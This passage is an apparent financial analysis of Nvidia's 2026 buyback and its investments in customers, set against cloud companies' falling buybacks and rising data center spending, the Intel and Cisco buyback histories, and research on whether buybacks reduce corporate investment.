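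Nvidia would keep some risk even without a guarantee. It had $3.3 billion invested in infrastructure financiers in July, and it is a founding investor in KKR's data center company Helix. If many borrowers defaulted, lenders would also sell or rent out the chips they seized, competing with Nvidia's new ones.

The $500 billion is more than the revenue Nvidia expects for all of fiscal 2027. If even part of it materializes, Nvidia could invest less of its own cash in customers, which would make the buyback much easier to afford. In *Filling In the Gaps in Nvidia’s $500 Billion Financing Pitch*, Campbell took the plan as a sign that Nvidia's role in financing was changing. But Nvidia has not withdrawn from financing its customers. It signed the $105 billion Ohio guarantee in the same month and spent another $15.7 billion on stakes the following quarter.

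### How circular financing works

Critics say that Nvidia pays for part of its own sales. Foroohar (2026), in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, calls this vendor financing, meaning that a seller funds its buyers, and compares it to a Jenga tower that could collapse. Suppose that Nvidia pays $2 billion for new shares in a cloud company:

1. The cloud company spends the $2 billion on Nvidia chips.
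2. Nvidia records $2 billion of revenue. At a gross margin of 75%, the chips cost it $500 million to make. After 17% tax on the remaining $1.5 billion, its profit is about $1.25 billion.
3. Investors see the profit. If they expect it to recur every year and value it at September's multiple of 16.5, Nvidia's market value rises by about $20 billion.

Nvidia's cash has fallen by about $750 million, the cost of the chips plus the tax, and it owns shares that cost $2 billion. Its free cash flow has still risen by $1.25 billion, because Nvidia's definition includes the chip sale but not the share purchase. Nvidia has promised shareholders half of its free cash flow, so such deals increase the amount it has promised while reducing the cash available to pay it.

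This is not improper if the cloud company finds enough paying users. It can then buy its next chips with its own money, and Nvidia's shares in it may gain value. If it finds too few users, its orders stop when Nvidia's money runs out, and the shares lose value too. James Kisner of Water Tower Research told Osmonbekov that this made Nvidia "double exposed".

The stakes also affect profit, because net income includes gains on shares Nvidia still holds. These gains made up $23.7 billion of the $141.4 billion Nvidia earned before tax in the first half of fiscal 2027. Earnings per share for the half were $4.85 including the gains and $4.09 by Nvidia's adjusted measure, which excludes them. In the third quarter, the gains fell to $1.8 billion. A fall in AI company valuations would turn them into losses. If the $99 billion portfolio lost half its value, the loss would equal about three-fourths of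 Nvidia's third-quarter net income, although Nvidia would not lose any cash at the time.

### Nvidia's reply and the size of the stakes

In a November 2025 memo to analysts, Nvidia denied that it relied on vendor financing to increase its revenue and said that its investments were a small fraction of that revenue. It also said that the companies it invested in raised most of their money elsewhere and earned most of their revenue from other customers.

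The claim about size was accurate at the time. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, Nvidia's purchases of stakes in other companies equaled 3% of its revenue. A year later, the figure was 20%.

| Quarter ending in | Revenue | Spent on stakes | Stakes as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $26.6 billion | 33% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $15.8 billion | 16% |
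| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $15.7 billion | 14% |
| All three quarters | $293.6 billion | $58.1 billion | 20% |

Even so, Nvidia's investments cannot explain most of its growth. If every dollar had come straight back as a chip order, revenue for the nine months without those orders would still have grown by 65% from a year earlier, instead of 99%. Much of the money surely did not come back that way, since some went to suppliers, and AI developers also spend on salaries, buildings and power.

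The calculation could also understate Nvidia's influence, because a company can borrow more after Nvidia invests in it. If every invested dollar let the recipient borrow another, and it spent both on Nvidia chips, the 20% would become 40%. The table also omits guarantees and rental agreements, which help customers borrow too, and the longer payment terms, which run from 90 days to a year.

The shortage of chips supports Nvidia's position. If other customers would have bought the same chips with their own money, investing in a cloud company affects who gets the chips more than how many Nvidia sells. In that case, though, the stake costs Nvidia the full $2 billion, because it could have sold the chips to others and kept the cash. In return, Nvidia gains a wider range of customers, who may be less able than the largest cloud companies to demand lower prices or design their own chips.

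The critics are therefore right that Nvidia's money now supports a substantial part of the demand for its chips, and Nvidia can no longer call its investments a small fraction of revenue. But most of its sales do not depend on these investments. The danger is greater in later years, when supply may have caught up with demand and customers will need new money to keep buying.

### What a dollar does in each use

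Nvidia could also spend the money on research or on buying whole companies.

| Use of a dollar | What Nvidia gets | What happens if AI demand falls | How quickly Nvidia can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyback | Fewer shares | Shareholders who stayed have overpaid those who sold | Within days or weeks |
| Stake in a customer | Shares, and often chip orders | The shares lose value and orders fall | At once for new deals, but it must keep its promises |
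| Research | Designs for future chips | Nvidia may not earn back the cost | Slowly, because it would lose engineers it needs later |
| Acquisition | A whole business | The business loses value | Before signing; afterwards it may owe a fee or have to sell |

A badly priced buyback only moves money between shareholders, while a failed investment or research project can destroy value for all of them. But a buyback also leaves the remaining shareholders owning more of a company that has less cash to get through a downturn.

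Research has been by far the most profitable of Nvidia's four uses of cash, since its chip designs earn nearly all its revenue, but the company can spend only a small part of its spare cash on it.

### Why antitrust law favors buybacks

Nvidia could spend much more on an acquisition than on research, but it would need permission from regulators. American companies must report most acquisitions above about $130 million to the government and wait before completing them. Even Nvidia's purchase of less than 5% of Intel needed clearance. In February 2022, Nvidia abandoned its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm after regulators opposed it, and lost $1.25 billion it had paid in advance.

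Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, whose website more than 18 million people use to share AI models and data. Huang announced a price of about $12.93 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*. By late October the Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). One possible concern is that Nvidia could use the site to favor models that run best on its own chips. Nvidia says Hugging Face will work with other chip and cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

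The department may end its inquiry without suing and let the deal proceed. But Hess (2026) reported in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* that it has also been investigating Nvidia's broader business practices for years. Nvidia would need about 18 purchases the size of Hugging Face to spend $235 billion, and regulators would probably object long before that, whereas a buyback needs no antitrust approval.

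These limits also make minority stakes and licenses more attractive. Nvidia obtained Groq's technology and staff without buying the company, and it has invested tens of billions of dollars in AI developers without controlling them. Antitrust law explains why Nvidia makes so few large acquisitions better than it explains the size of the buyback, because Nvidia could buy more minority stakes instead of its own shares if it thought they were worth having.

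### What Nvidia's executives put first

In May, Kress ranked research and strategic investment above payouts to shareholders. On the earnings call of November 17, she seemed to move payouts higher, calling returns to shareholders a "super top priority" and saying that Nvidia intended to use the whole remaining authorization by the end of fiscal 2028. But she also said that suppliers were "working feverishly to build more" and might need capital, and that helping them was a very good use of Nvidia's money. She did not say whether shareholders or suppliers would come first if there wasn't enough money for both.

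Nvidia's spending has shifted toward buybacks. It spent $7 billion more on stakes than on its own shares in the April quarter, but about $6 billion less in the October quarter. Most of that shift happened by July, before the board approved the larger buyback.

Kress also sounded cautious about financing customers' data centers. She said it took "a lot of work" to decide whether such investments were right for Nvidia, and that the company looked closely at each customer's strength and plans. Kisner expected her to continue Huang's strategy with slightly more caution. Uberti and colleagues reported that Nvidia would "remain disciplined", which suggests that Nvidia did not see this caution as a new policy.

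The figures do not clearly show that Nvidia had become more selective. In the October quarter, spending on stakes barely changed and commitments to neoclouds fell, but guarantees rose. Any change Kress made in November would not appear in those figures. It also may not last, because she was speaking as interim chief executive after Huang resigned that month, and he returned to the job on November 23.

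## Alphabet and other cloud companies: fewer buybacks, more data centers

Several of Nvidia's largest customers have cut buybacks while Nvidia has expanded its own. Alphabet bought back $45.7 billion of its shares in 2025 and none in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together cut buybacks by 83% from a year earlier and doubled their capital spending, which goes mostly into data centers and the machines inside them. Part of that spending becomes revenue for Nvidia, which passes some of it on to its shareholders.

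### Alphabet went from buying shares to selling them

Alphabet spent $61.5 billion on buybacks in 2023 and $62.2 billion in 2024, according to Webull. The table shows what changed after that, based on the company's report for the June quarter (Alphabet, 2026) and September-quarter figures from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

| Alphabet | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
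|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $91.4 billion | $132.0 billion |
| Free cash flow | $73 billion | −$4.8 billion |
| Buybacks | $45.7 billion | None |
| New shares sold to investors | None | $62.0 billion |
| Long-term debt at the end | $46.5 billion | $98.2 billion in June, before $28.7 billion of new notes |

Alphabet's long-term debt was only about $11 billion at the end of 2024. Its capital spending is still rising, and it needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to meet its plan for the year.

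Alphabet gave no explicit reason for the halt in its June report. It said that repurchases depend on business and market conditions and "other investment opportunities", and that the money from its share sales would go partly toward AI infrastructure. Hoffman linked the halt to AI spending, and the figures strongly support that link. The board has not withdrawn its permission for buybacks, and in June Alphabet still had $69.5 billion left of the $70 billion authorized in April 2025.

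Along with capital spending, changes in inventory, unpaid customer bills, tax payments and similar items helped make free cash flow negative. These items used $17.4 billion of cash in the September quarter, whereas a year earlier they had added $3.8 billion. Without that swing, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion, half of what it was a year earlier, instead of −$9.1 billion.

Alphabet's cash and marketable securities nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to $242 billion, so it wasn't running out of money either. It could have continued its buybacks, but only by spending those savings or raising even more from investors. Its net income of $174.8 billion for the half-year did little to fund buybacks, because $135.8 billion of the pretax profit came from gains on securities, and most of those gains had brought in no cash.

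Alphabet's higher share price is another possible reason, though the company did not mention it. In the first half of 2025 it bought back 164 million shares for $28.6 billion, or about $174 each. In June 2026 it sold 86 million ordinary shares for $30.5 billion, or about $354 each, including $10 billion worth to an affiliate of Berkshire Hathaway. (It also sold $19 billion of preferred shares that will later convert into ordinary ones.) Alphabet therefore raised slightly more from selling ordinary shares than it had spent on buybacks a year earlier, and sold only about half as many shares as it had bought.

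Selling shares is the opposite of a buyback, so it benefits existing shareholders when the price is above what the shares are worth. Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.64% on October 29, 2026, to close at $283.82, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Judged by that price, both the purchases at $174 and the sales at $354 benefited shareholders who kept their shares.

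### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle

Microsoft was the only one of the four biggest AI spenders (Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) to buy back shares in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Stock Buybacks Vanish as AI Spending Spree Eats Up Cash* (2026). It bought back $3.4 billion, the group's lowest total in nearly a decade.

Reuters later added Oracle and compared the first nine months of 2025 and 2026, according to 东方财富网's *回购金额骤降83%！微软、谷歌、亚马逊、Meta、甲骨文曝出大消息* (2026). The table combines Alphabet's own figures with the totals in 李's *微软等五大科技巨头因AI开支大砍八成回购 股东回报比例创至少15年新低* (2026). Some of the 2025 amounts are approximate because they are derived from growth rates.

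| January to September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations, all five | $421 billion | $542.9 billion |
| Capital spending, Alphabet | $64 billion | $132 billion |
| Capital spending, the other four | $214 billion | $425 billion |
| Free cash flow, all five | $143.5 billion | −$14.0 billion |
| Buybacks, Alphabet and Meta | $66.5 billion | None |
| Buybacks, Microsoft and Oracle | $15.3 billion | $13.6 billion, nearly all by Microsoft |
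| Buybacks, Amazon | None | None |
| Dividends, all five | $33.9 billion | $37.0 billion |

Amazon has not bought back shares since 2022 and pays no dividend. The others kept their dividends and cut buybacks, as one would expect if investors see a dividend as a promise. Buybacks and dividends together fell from 27.4% of cash from operations to 9.3%, the lowest proportion in at least 15 years.

The suspended buybacks paid for only part of the new data centers. Capital spending rose by about $280 billion. Growth in cash from operations covered about $122 billion of that, and lower buybacks covered $68 billion, or a quarter. The remaining $90 billion or so came from savings, borrowing and the sale of new shares.

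A company can also stop its buybacks only once, which frees the same sum every year and helps sustain a higher level of spending but does not pay for the next increase. The five companies had only $13.6 billion of buybacks left to cut, so they will have to fund further growth in capital spending from higher cash flow or outside investors.

### Why Nvidia can do both

Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies, chiefly the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, to make them, so it does not need to own factories. Its customers pay for the data center buildings, power supply and finished machines. Nvidia's capital spending was $4.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, or 2.5% of its revenue. Alphabet's was $80.6 billion in the first half of 2026, or 35% of revenue.

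Nvidia also gets its money back much sooner than a cloud company does. It buys parts, sells the product and collects the cash, usually within months. A cloud company pays for a machine up front and earns the money back over several years by renting it out or running its own services on it.

Cloud companies deduct the cost of property and equipment from profit gradually, as depreciation, over the years they use it, so their profit can rise while their cash runs out. In the September quarter, Alphabet's operating income rose 30% to $40.6 billion, after $8.4 billion of depreciation on property and equipment. It spent $51.4 billion on new property and equipment in the same quarter. If spending stayed at that level, quarterly depreciation would eventually approach it, rising by about $43 billion. That increase is more than Alphabet's operating income for the quarter, so the company would need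 much more revenue from its data centers just to keep its profit where it is.

Nvidia's business is somewhat more financially demanding than its low capital spending suggests, because that figure excludes supply commitments and guarantees that could use up cash in a downturn. These obligations cost Nvidia little while the market is growing, which is why it can currently return large sums to shareholders and its customers can't.

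### From a canceled buyback to Nvidia's shareholders

Suppose a cloud company cancels $100 million of buybacks and spends the money on a data center. Half of it goes to Nvidia and the other half pays for the building, electrical equipment and other suppliers' hardware. (The true proportion varies. Alphabet's would probably be lower than most, since it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and even sells them in competition with Nvidia.)

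1. Nvidia delivers $50 million of chips and systems, and records the revenue at once. At October's average, it collects the cash about two months later.
2. Nvidia pays its suppliers, employees and taxes. At the rate of the first half of fiscal 2027, about $20 million of the $50 million becomes free cash flow.
3. Nvidia spends about $11 million on buybacks and pays just under $2 million in dividends.
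4. It also spends about $12 million on shares in other companies, some of which will use the money to buy more Nvidia chips. These uses add up to more than $20 million because Nvidia borrowed as well.

Nvidia's shareholders receive about $13 million of the $100 million that the cloud company did not pay its own shareholders. The cloud company's shareholders instead own a larger data center, which may be worth more or less than it cost.

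Many people own both Nvidia and the cloud companies through index funds, and the shift in buybacks from the cloud companies to Nvidia has so far meant less cash for these investors. The five cloud companies spent $68 billion less on buybacks in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. Nvidia's buybacks rose by about $25 billion over nearly the same months, offsetting a little over a third of the drop.

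The loss of buybacks will also affect the cloud companies' earnings per share. According to 李, the Dutch bank ING calculated that Alphabet reduced its share count by 9.5% between the end of 2020 and the end of 2025, which added about 2% a year to its earnings per share. In the first half of 2026, the count rose by 1.2%.

### What Nvidia's payouts depend on

Nvidia's capital return therefore depends on customers continuing to spend money that they used to return to their own shareholders, who could ask for it back. The five companies would have had to cut capital spending by 23%, to about $427 billion, to return as much as they did in the first nine months of 2025 without drawing on savings or outside money.

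If half of Nvidia's revenue came from these companies and that half fell by the same 23%, total revenue would drop by about 12%. The buyback plan would face a $33 billion shortfall even if revenue only stopped growing, and this drop would widen it, although other customers might buy some of the chips while supply is short.

So far the cloud companies show little sign of cutting spending. Amazon still expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, and the others have indicated that theirs will rise further. Alphabet has also signed contracts that it can't easily leave. In June it had $811 billion of purchase commitments and other obligations, mostly for technical infrastructure and inventory, of which $201 billion was short-term. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by September Alphabet's filing listed $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending past 2031.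 An unknown part of this will go to Nvidia.

The cloud companies can also borrow much more. Wallstreetcn's *美股四季度“逼空”信号浮现* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs's forecast that the companies will sell $420 billion of bonds in 2027, and Morgan Stanley's estimate that their cash equals 132% of their debt. Given those figures, lenders are unlikely to force them to stop spending on data centers soon.

Shareholders may be less patient. Mark Schilsky of JPMorgan told clients in October that investors pay far more attention to earnings per share than to free cash flow. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% a week or so later, which suggests that investors care about cash flow too, although they were also worried about Search advertising. Ehren Stanhope of the investment firm Franklin Templeton thought that companies that had spent 15 years returning surplus capital to investors might increasingly ask them for capital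 instead. In that case, Nvidia's buyback would depend partly on how willing investors are to finance its customers.

### Did American buybacks really fall by half?

When Nvidia announced its $150 billion increase, Reuters reported in a story carried by KSL that stock buybacks had fallen "about 50%" from July through September 23. The story doesn't specify whether this means completed purchases or new announcements, which companies it covers, or what period it compares them with.

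The figure almost certainly does not describe a year-over-year change in large American companies' completed purchases. S&P 500 companies bought back a record $825.4 billion of shares in the first nine months of 2026, 15% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Jeffrey Yale Rubin of the research firm Birinyi Associates, cited in 金融界's *鲁宾称2026年前三季度标普500成分股公司回购8254亿美元，创同期历史新高* (2026). If purchases had halved in the third quarter, first-half purchases would have had to rise by nearly 50% to produce that total, but Goldman Sachs put the first-half increase at 15%, according to Wallstreetcn's *企业回购重启，华尔街最大买家即将按下买入键？* (2026).

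The date also suggests that the reported fall was in newly announced buybacks rather than completed purchases. New announcements are public immediately, but on September 28 companies had not yet published the quarterly reports needed to add up purchases made through September 23. Alternatively, a bank could have measured the buyback orders passing through its own trading desk. Goldman Sachs found that activity in October was about 40% below the year's daily average because of blackout periods, so a fall of this kind can be seasonal.

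If Reuters meant announcements, the drop was temporary. By November 30, S&P 500 companies had announced $1.59 trillion of buybacks in 2026, up 22% from a year earlier and also a record. Nvidia's September increase was more than 9% of that. But a few huge authorizations can hide weakness elsewhere. In June, Wall Street Horizon (2026) found that companies were announcing fewer buyback plans and that the value of repurchases was at a multi-year low in relative terms.

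Excluding the five cloud companies from Birinyi's totals, buybacks by the rest of the S&P 500 rose about 28%. Banks and energy companies were among those that bought more. Worldwide, buybacks rose 26.8% to $572 billion in the second quarter, and technology companies overtook financial ones as the largest source, according to research by the fund manager Janus Henderson in Investment Week's *Global share buybacks jump 26.8% to £572bn as technology overtakes financials* (2026).

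Nvidia accounts for a growing share of S&P 500 buybacks. Companies in the index spent an average of $275 billion a quarter on buybacks in the first nine months of 2026. If that total stayed the same and Nvidia spent the $45 billion a quarter needed to meet its forecast, Nvidia would account for about a sixth of it.

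## Intel and Cisco: large buybacks by earlier technology leaders

Critics of buybacks often cite Intel and Cisco, two American technology companies that spent heavily on their own shares and fell behind foreign rivals. Intel lost its lead in chip manufacturing and later needed money from the government and from Nvidia. Cisco, which makes computer networking equipment, was the world's most valuable company in March 2000 but never became a leading supplier to phone companies. Buybacks probably made Intel's recovery harder, but the evidence doesn't show that they caused either company's problems.

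### Intel paid for factories and buybacks at the same time

Intel designs processors and makes most of them in its own factories. William Lazonick, an economist and longtime critic of buybacks, co-wrote the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How Intel Financialized and Lost Leadership in Semiconductor Fabrication*, which gives these totals:

| Intel | 2011–2015 | 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Buybacks | $36 billion | $45 billion |
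| Dividends | $22 billion | $27 billion |
| Plant and equipment | $50 billion | $67 billion |
| Research and development | $53 billion | $66 billion |

Intel's buybacks and dividends equaled 102% of its net income in the earlier period. Intel could pay out that much and still build factories because research costs had already been deducted from net income. Over the ten years, it also recorded $87 billion of depreciation, an expense that uses no cash, and raised $45 billion of long-term debt.

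Intel's trouble began in manufacturing. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing technology with a number of nanometers, and a smaller number generally means more densely packed transistors. Intel's 10-nanometer process ran years late. Its output had been limited since 2018, and in 2021 Intel still made almost all its main processors at 14 nanometers. TSMC and South Korea's Samsung had moved from 7 to 5 nanometers in 2020. Labels are not strictly comparable between companies, but Intel had clearly lost its lead.

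The common technical explanation is that Intel attempted an unusually large jump in transistor density without extreme ultraviolet lithography, a newer method of printing very fine patterns on chips. TSMC began using that method in 2019.

A shortage of money explains much less of why Intel fell behind. Intel spent an average of $15.2 billion a year on plant and equipment from 2018 to 2020, not far below the $17.2 billion TSMC spent in 2020. Lazonick himself acknowledges in the article he co-wrote that buybacks had not limited the cash available for factories, and Whole Community News (2026) quotes him as writing that Intel fell behind "not because it lacked cash".

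He blames management's priorities instead. Intel paid its chief executives largely in shares, which in his view gave them a reason to lift the share price with buybacks and neglect the slow work of improving production. Robert Swan, who ran Intel from 2018 to early 2021, had spent his career in finance. According to a report quoted by the blog MishTalk, Intel's workforce shrank in four of the seven years from 2013 to 2020, and the company lost technical talent. Management's priorities may well be part of the explanation, but this is hard to test. Executives can neglect engineering without buying back shares, and executives paid in shares also gain when a new manufacturing process works.

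The order of events also suggests that buybacks did not cause the failure. Annual buybacks were 186% higher under Swan than under his predecessor, so the heaviest spending came when the 10-nanometer process was already in trouble. In 2019 and 2020 Intel spent $27.8 billion on buybacks, slightly more than on research, and soon afterwards it needed far more money for factories.

Pat Gelsinger, an engineer, took over as Intel's chief executive in February 2021 and said the company would focus much less on buybacks. It bought another $1.5 billion of shares in his first weeks and then stopped. Gelsinger planned two new factories in Arizona and lobbied for public subsidies. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10% in exchange for $8.9 billion it had already awarded Intel. Nvidia invested $5 billion in December. The two sums total $13.9 billion, half of what Intel spent on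 buybacks in 2019 and 2020.

The prices made this worse for Intel's shareholders, because Nvidia paid $23.28 a share and Intel had bought back its own shares at around $50 in those two years. Lazonick told the Institute for New Economic Thinking that the government's stake diluted existing shareholders. If Intel had kept the $27.8 billion, it could have paid for more of its own recovery and sold fewer shares at a low price, although the money would not have fixed the 10-nanometer process.

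### Cisco started buying after its shares had collapsed

Cisco's shares peaked at $82 on March 27, 2000, when the company was worth $569 billion, according to *The Pursuit of Shareholder Value* (Carpenter and Lazonick, 2023). A year later they had fallen 78%, to $17.99. Cisco announced its buyback program on September 14, 2001, so buybacks can't have caused the crash.

Cisco's high starting valuation explains the shares' poor return much better. At the peak, Cisco's market value was 30 times its revenue for the fiscal year that ended four months later. Its revenue nearly tripled, from $18.9 billion in fiscal 2000 to $51.6 billion in fiscal 2022, but the shares did not regain their record close until December 2025. Nvidia's market value on the day of its September announcement was about 13 times its expected revenue for fiscal 2027, which also ends four months later.

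From October 2001 to October 2022, Cisco spent $152.3 billion on buybacks, or 95% of its net income. Buybacks were largest relative to profit in fiscal 2003 to 2007, when they totaled $41.3 billion, or 155% of net income. Four of Cisco's announcements gave running totals up to July 2003, April 2007, October 2007 and October 2010, which can be used to calculate roughly what it paid in each period.

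| Period | Spent on buybacks | Average price per share |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to July 2003 | $7.8 billion | $14 |
| July 2003 to April 2007 | $33.9 billion | $21 |
| April to October 2007 | $4.5 billion | $30 |
| October 2007 to October 2010 | About $20 billion | $23 |

Cisco paid its highest prices just before the financial crisis, but even those look low today. The data site Equibles lists Cisco's market value at $472 billion, or about $120 a share. Shareholders who sold to the company in those years gave up a large gain to those who kept their shares, though it took a long time to arrive.

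Cisco's share count fell 46%, from about 7.3 billion in 2001 to 3.94 billion in its accounts for October 2025. Apple, the favorable case among large buyback programs, had almost the same percentage drop. Cisco's count fell slowly at first because the company was also issuing shares to employees, whose unexercised options at one point equaled 23.7% of all shares. Cisco had bought 3.2 billion shares by October 2010, but its count in September 2012 was still 5.3 billion, only 2 billion lower than in 2001, because new shares had replaced more than a third of those it bought.

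Carpenter and Lazonick are less concerned with the share price than with the products Cisco failed to develop. In the late 1990s, Cisco tried to become a major supplier to phone companies and put almost $10 billion into optical networking, which sends data as light through glass fibers. It wound down the effort in the early 2000s. In 2009, it passed up a division of the bankrupt Canadian company Nortel, which its smaller rival Ciena bought for $769 million. China's Huawei, Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia came to dominate the market.

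Cisco could easily have afforded the Nortel division, which cost less than 2% of what Cisco spent on buybacks from fiscal 2003 to 2007. It also had the money to buy the set-top box maker Scientific Atlanta for $7.1 billion in 2006, a business it agreed to sell for $600 million in 2015. Cisco began retreating from optical networking in April 2001, five months before the buyback program, when it announced layoffs after phone companies had cut their orders. The phone companies had also resisted Cisco's proposal to replace their equipment all at once.

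Carpenter and Lazonick write that the buybacks did more harm by distorting executives' priorities than by using up funds. They also blame Cisco's reliance on contract manufacturers and resellers, which kept it from learning what phone companies needed. But Cisco adopted that model in the 1990s, before the large buybacks. The buybacks may have made it easier for management to give up on a difficult market, but a company with the same structure could have failed there without them.

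Cisco's main business, networking, was still growing after two decades of buybacks. Narcisi (2026) reported in *Cisco CEO Sees 'Multi-Billion-Dollar Networking Super Cycle' As Agentic AI Demand Surges* that quarterly revenue rose 24% and networking revenue 43%, and that Cisco expected $9 billion of revenue from AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027.

### Do buybacks starve investment?

Lazonick (2026) argues in *Corporate Finance in the Theory of Innovative Enterprise* that innovation depends on people learning together over many years, and that profits kept in the company are the main source of long-term funding for it. Buybacks give those profits to people who mostly bought their shares from other investors and never gave the company any money. Among 216 large American companies, buybacks rose from 4.4% of net income in 1981–1983 to 62.2% in 2017–2019. Dividends took another half in both periods.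 Lazonick lists Nvidia among the ten largest nonfinancial buyers of their own shares in 2024.

Wang and Fried (2018) reply in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows* that such figures count only the money going out. S&P 500 companies paid shareholders $7 trillion from 2007 to 2016, more than 96% of their net income. But companies also issue shares, and smaller companies issue more than they buy back. Across all American public companies, payouts minus new shares came to only 41% of net income. Investment and cash holdings both rose over the decade, which one would not expect if companies were short of capital.

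The 41% figure depends on counting shares given to employees or used for acquisitions as money coming in. Lazonick correctly objects that share awards bring in no cash, and even cost some when the company pays employees' taxes on them. Paying employees in shares does save cash the company would otherwise have spent on wages, but that saving is already included in the cash left for uses such as building a factory, so adding the value of the shares would count it twice.

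Wang and Fried also argue that the cash is reinvested elsewhere, as does the finance professor Alex Edmans. Shareholders who sell to a mature company can put the proceeds into a younger one with better projects. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Short-termism*, companies outside the S&P 500 took in $520 billion of equity from 2005 to 2014, about 16% of the net payouts by S&P 500 companies. This supports the argument but leaves most of the money unaccounted for. Some of the rest will have gone to private companies or into bonds, and people will have spent some.

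Roe (2021), in *Looking for the Economy‐Wide Effects of Stock Market Short‐Termism*, reports that capital spending has fallen faster in Europe and Japan, where companies face less pressure from shareholders. American stock markets are therefore probably not a major reason for the decline in the United States.

These totals are a poor guide to any single company. If Intel's buyback money ended up in a promising biotechnology startup, the economy as a whole may have gained even though the United States lost its lead in making advanced chips. Lazonick is more concerned with losses of that kind, while his critics focus more on the economy as a whole, which is one reason the dispute has lasted so long.

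It is also hard to tell whether buybacks cause low investment or merely accompany it, because companies with few good projects tend to invest less and buy back more. *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* (Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, 2015) addresses this by comparing companies that would just miss analysts' earnings forecasts without a buyback with companies that would just meet them. For example, if analysts expect $3.00 a share and a company with a billion shares is heading for $2.99, it can spend $600 million on 10 million shares at $60 and report $3.01, even after losing some interest on the cash. A company already heading for $3.00 has no such reason to buy. The two companies are otherwise much alike, so any later difference in their investment is probably due to the buyback.

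The economists applied this to American companies from 1988 to 2010. Those that would have just missed the forecast without a buyback were more than twice as likely to buy back enough shares to add a cent to earnings per share. Over the next four quarters they cut capital spending by about 10% of the average, jobs by 5% and research by 3%. The effect was weak or absent among companies that could not afford such buybacks or did not mention earnings per share in the documents they send shareholders before annual meetings, which makes it more likely that the buybacks caused the cuts.

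*How Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?* (Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues, 2026) followed up with plant-level census data and found that the incentive to make such buybacks also lowered productivity. Companies invested less in productive technology and divided resources among their plants less efficiently.

This is the best evidence for Lazonick's view, but it covers only buybacks meant to meet an earnings forecast. The 2015 paper found that these did not harm shareholders on average, and it could not test buybacks made for other reasons.

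Research on buybacks in general is more favorable. Brockman, Lee and Salas compared companies that buy back shares with public and private companies that have similar growth opportunities but don't buy back shares. They found no sign that buybacks reduce capital spending, research or employment, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Share repurchases do not discourage investment* (2025). This is consistent with the earlier result, because an average over all buybacks can hide harm from one kind. The finding also depends on how well they measured growth opportunities, which outsiders can't observe directly.

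Other researchers, writing for the Cato Institute, studied 17 countries that legalized buybacks between 1985 and 2010. They found that investment by public companies rose by 8.0% to 9.8% after legalization, whereas earlier research on the same legal changes had found that it fell. The whole increase came from companies that bought back no shares in the first two years. So having the option of a buyback may be useful to a company, perhaps because investors are more willing to supply money they expect to get back, but the study doesn't show that buybacks themselves raise investment.

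### Nvidia's research spending

Nvidia's buybacks don't resemble the ones that Almeida and colleagues found harmful, which companies made to meet earnings forecasts. Nvidia spent almost $20 billion on 94 million of its shares in the July 2026 quarter. Even if it had bought them all on the first day, the purchases would have added less than one cent to quarterly earnings of $2.46 a share, so buybacks are a very expensive way for a company this large to meet a forecast.

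Research has also grown about as fast as buybacks. The table uses the cash flow and income statements that NVIDIA published in August.

| First half of | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $90.8 billion | $177.8 billion | +96% |
| Research and development | $8.3 billion | $13.4 billion | +62% |
| Buybacks | $23.8 billion | $39.0 billion | +64% |
| Dividends | $0.5 billion | $6.3 billion | 13 times as much |
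| Purchases of shares in other companies | $1.2 billion | $42.4 billion | 34 times as much |

In both years Nvidia spent about 34 cents on research for every dollar of buybacks. Research fell from 9.1% of revenue to 7.5%, but Nvidia could have afforded to keep it at 9.1%. That would have cost another $2.8 billion, or 7% of what the company spent on buybacks. Designing a chip costs about the same however many Nvidia sells, so research spending doesn't need to double when revenue doubles in a year. Nvidia's stakes in other companies grew far faster than its buybacks and would be the more obvious competitor for research money.

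Nvidia pays out a much smaller share of its profit than Intel did. Buybacks and dividends took 38% of Nvidia's net income in the first half of fiscal 2027, or 31% after subtracting new shares for employees, as Wang and Fried would. Nvidia looks worse on research spending relative to buybacks. Intel spent $1.47 on research for every dollar of buybacks from 2016 to 2020, over four times Nvidia's figure, but Nvidia's low ratio mostly reflects how profitable it is.

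That will change if Nvidia keeps to its forecast. Buybacks of $45 billion a quarter would be more than six times what it spent on research in the July quarter, and payouts would rise to about three-fourths of net income. That share would still be lower than at Intel and Cisco, and the buybacks would reduce research spending only if cash ran short. Kress has ranked research above payouts, and Nvidia bought back no shares from fiscal 2020 to 2022.

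No project is publicly known to have gone unfunded because of the buybacks, but this is weak evidence that none did, since companies seldom announce the ideas they turn down. The limits Nvidia discusses are physical, especially the supply of memory.

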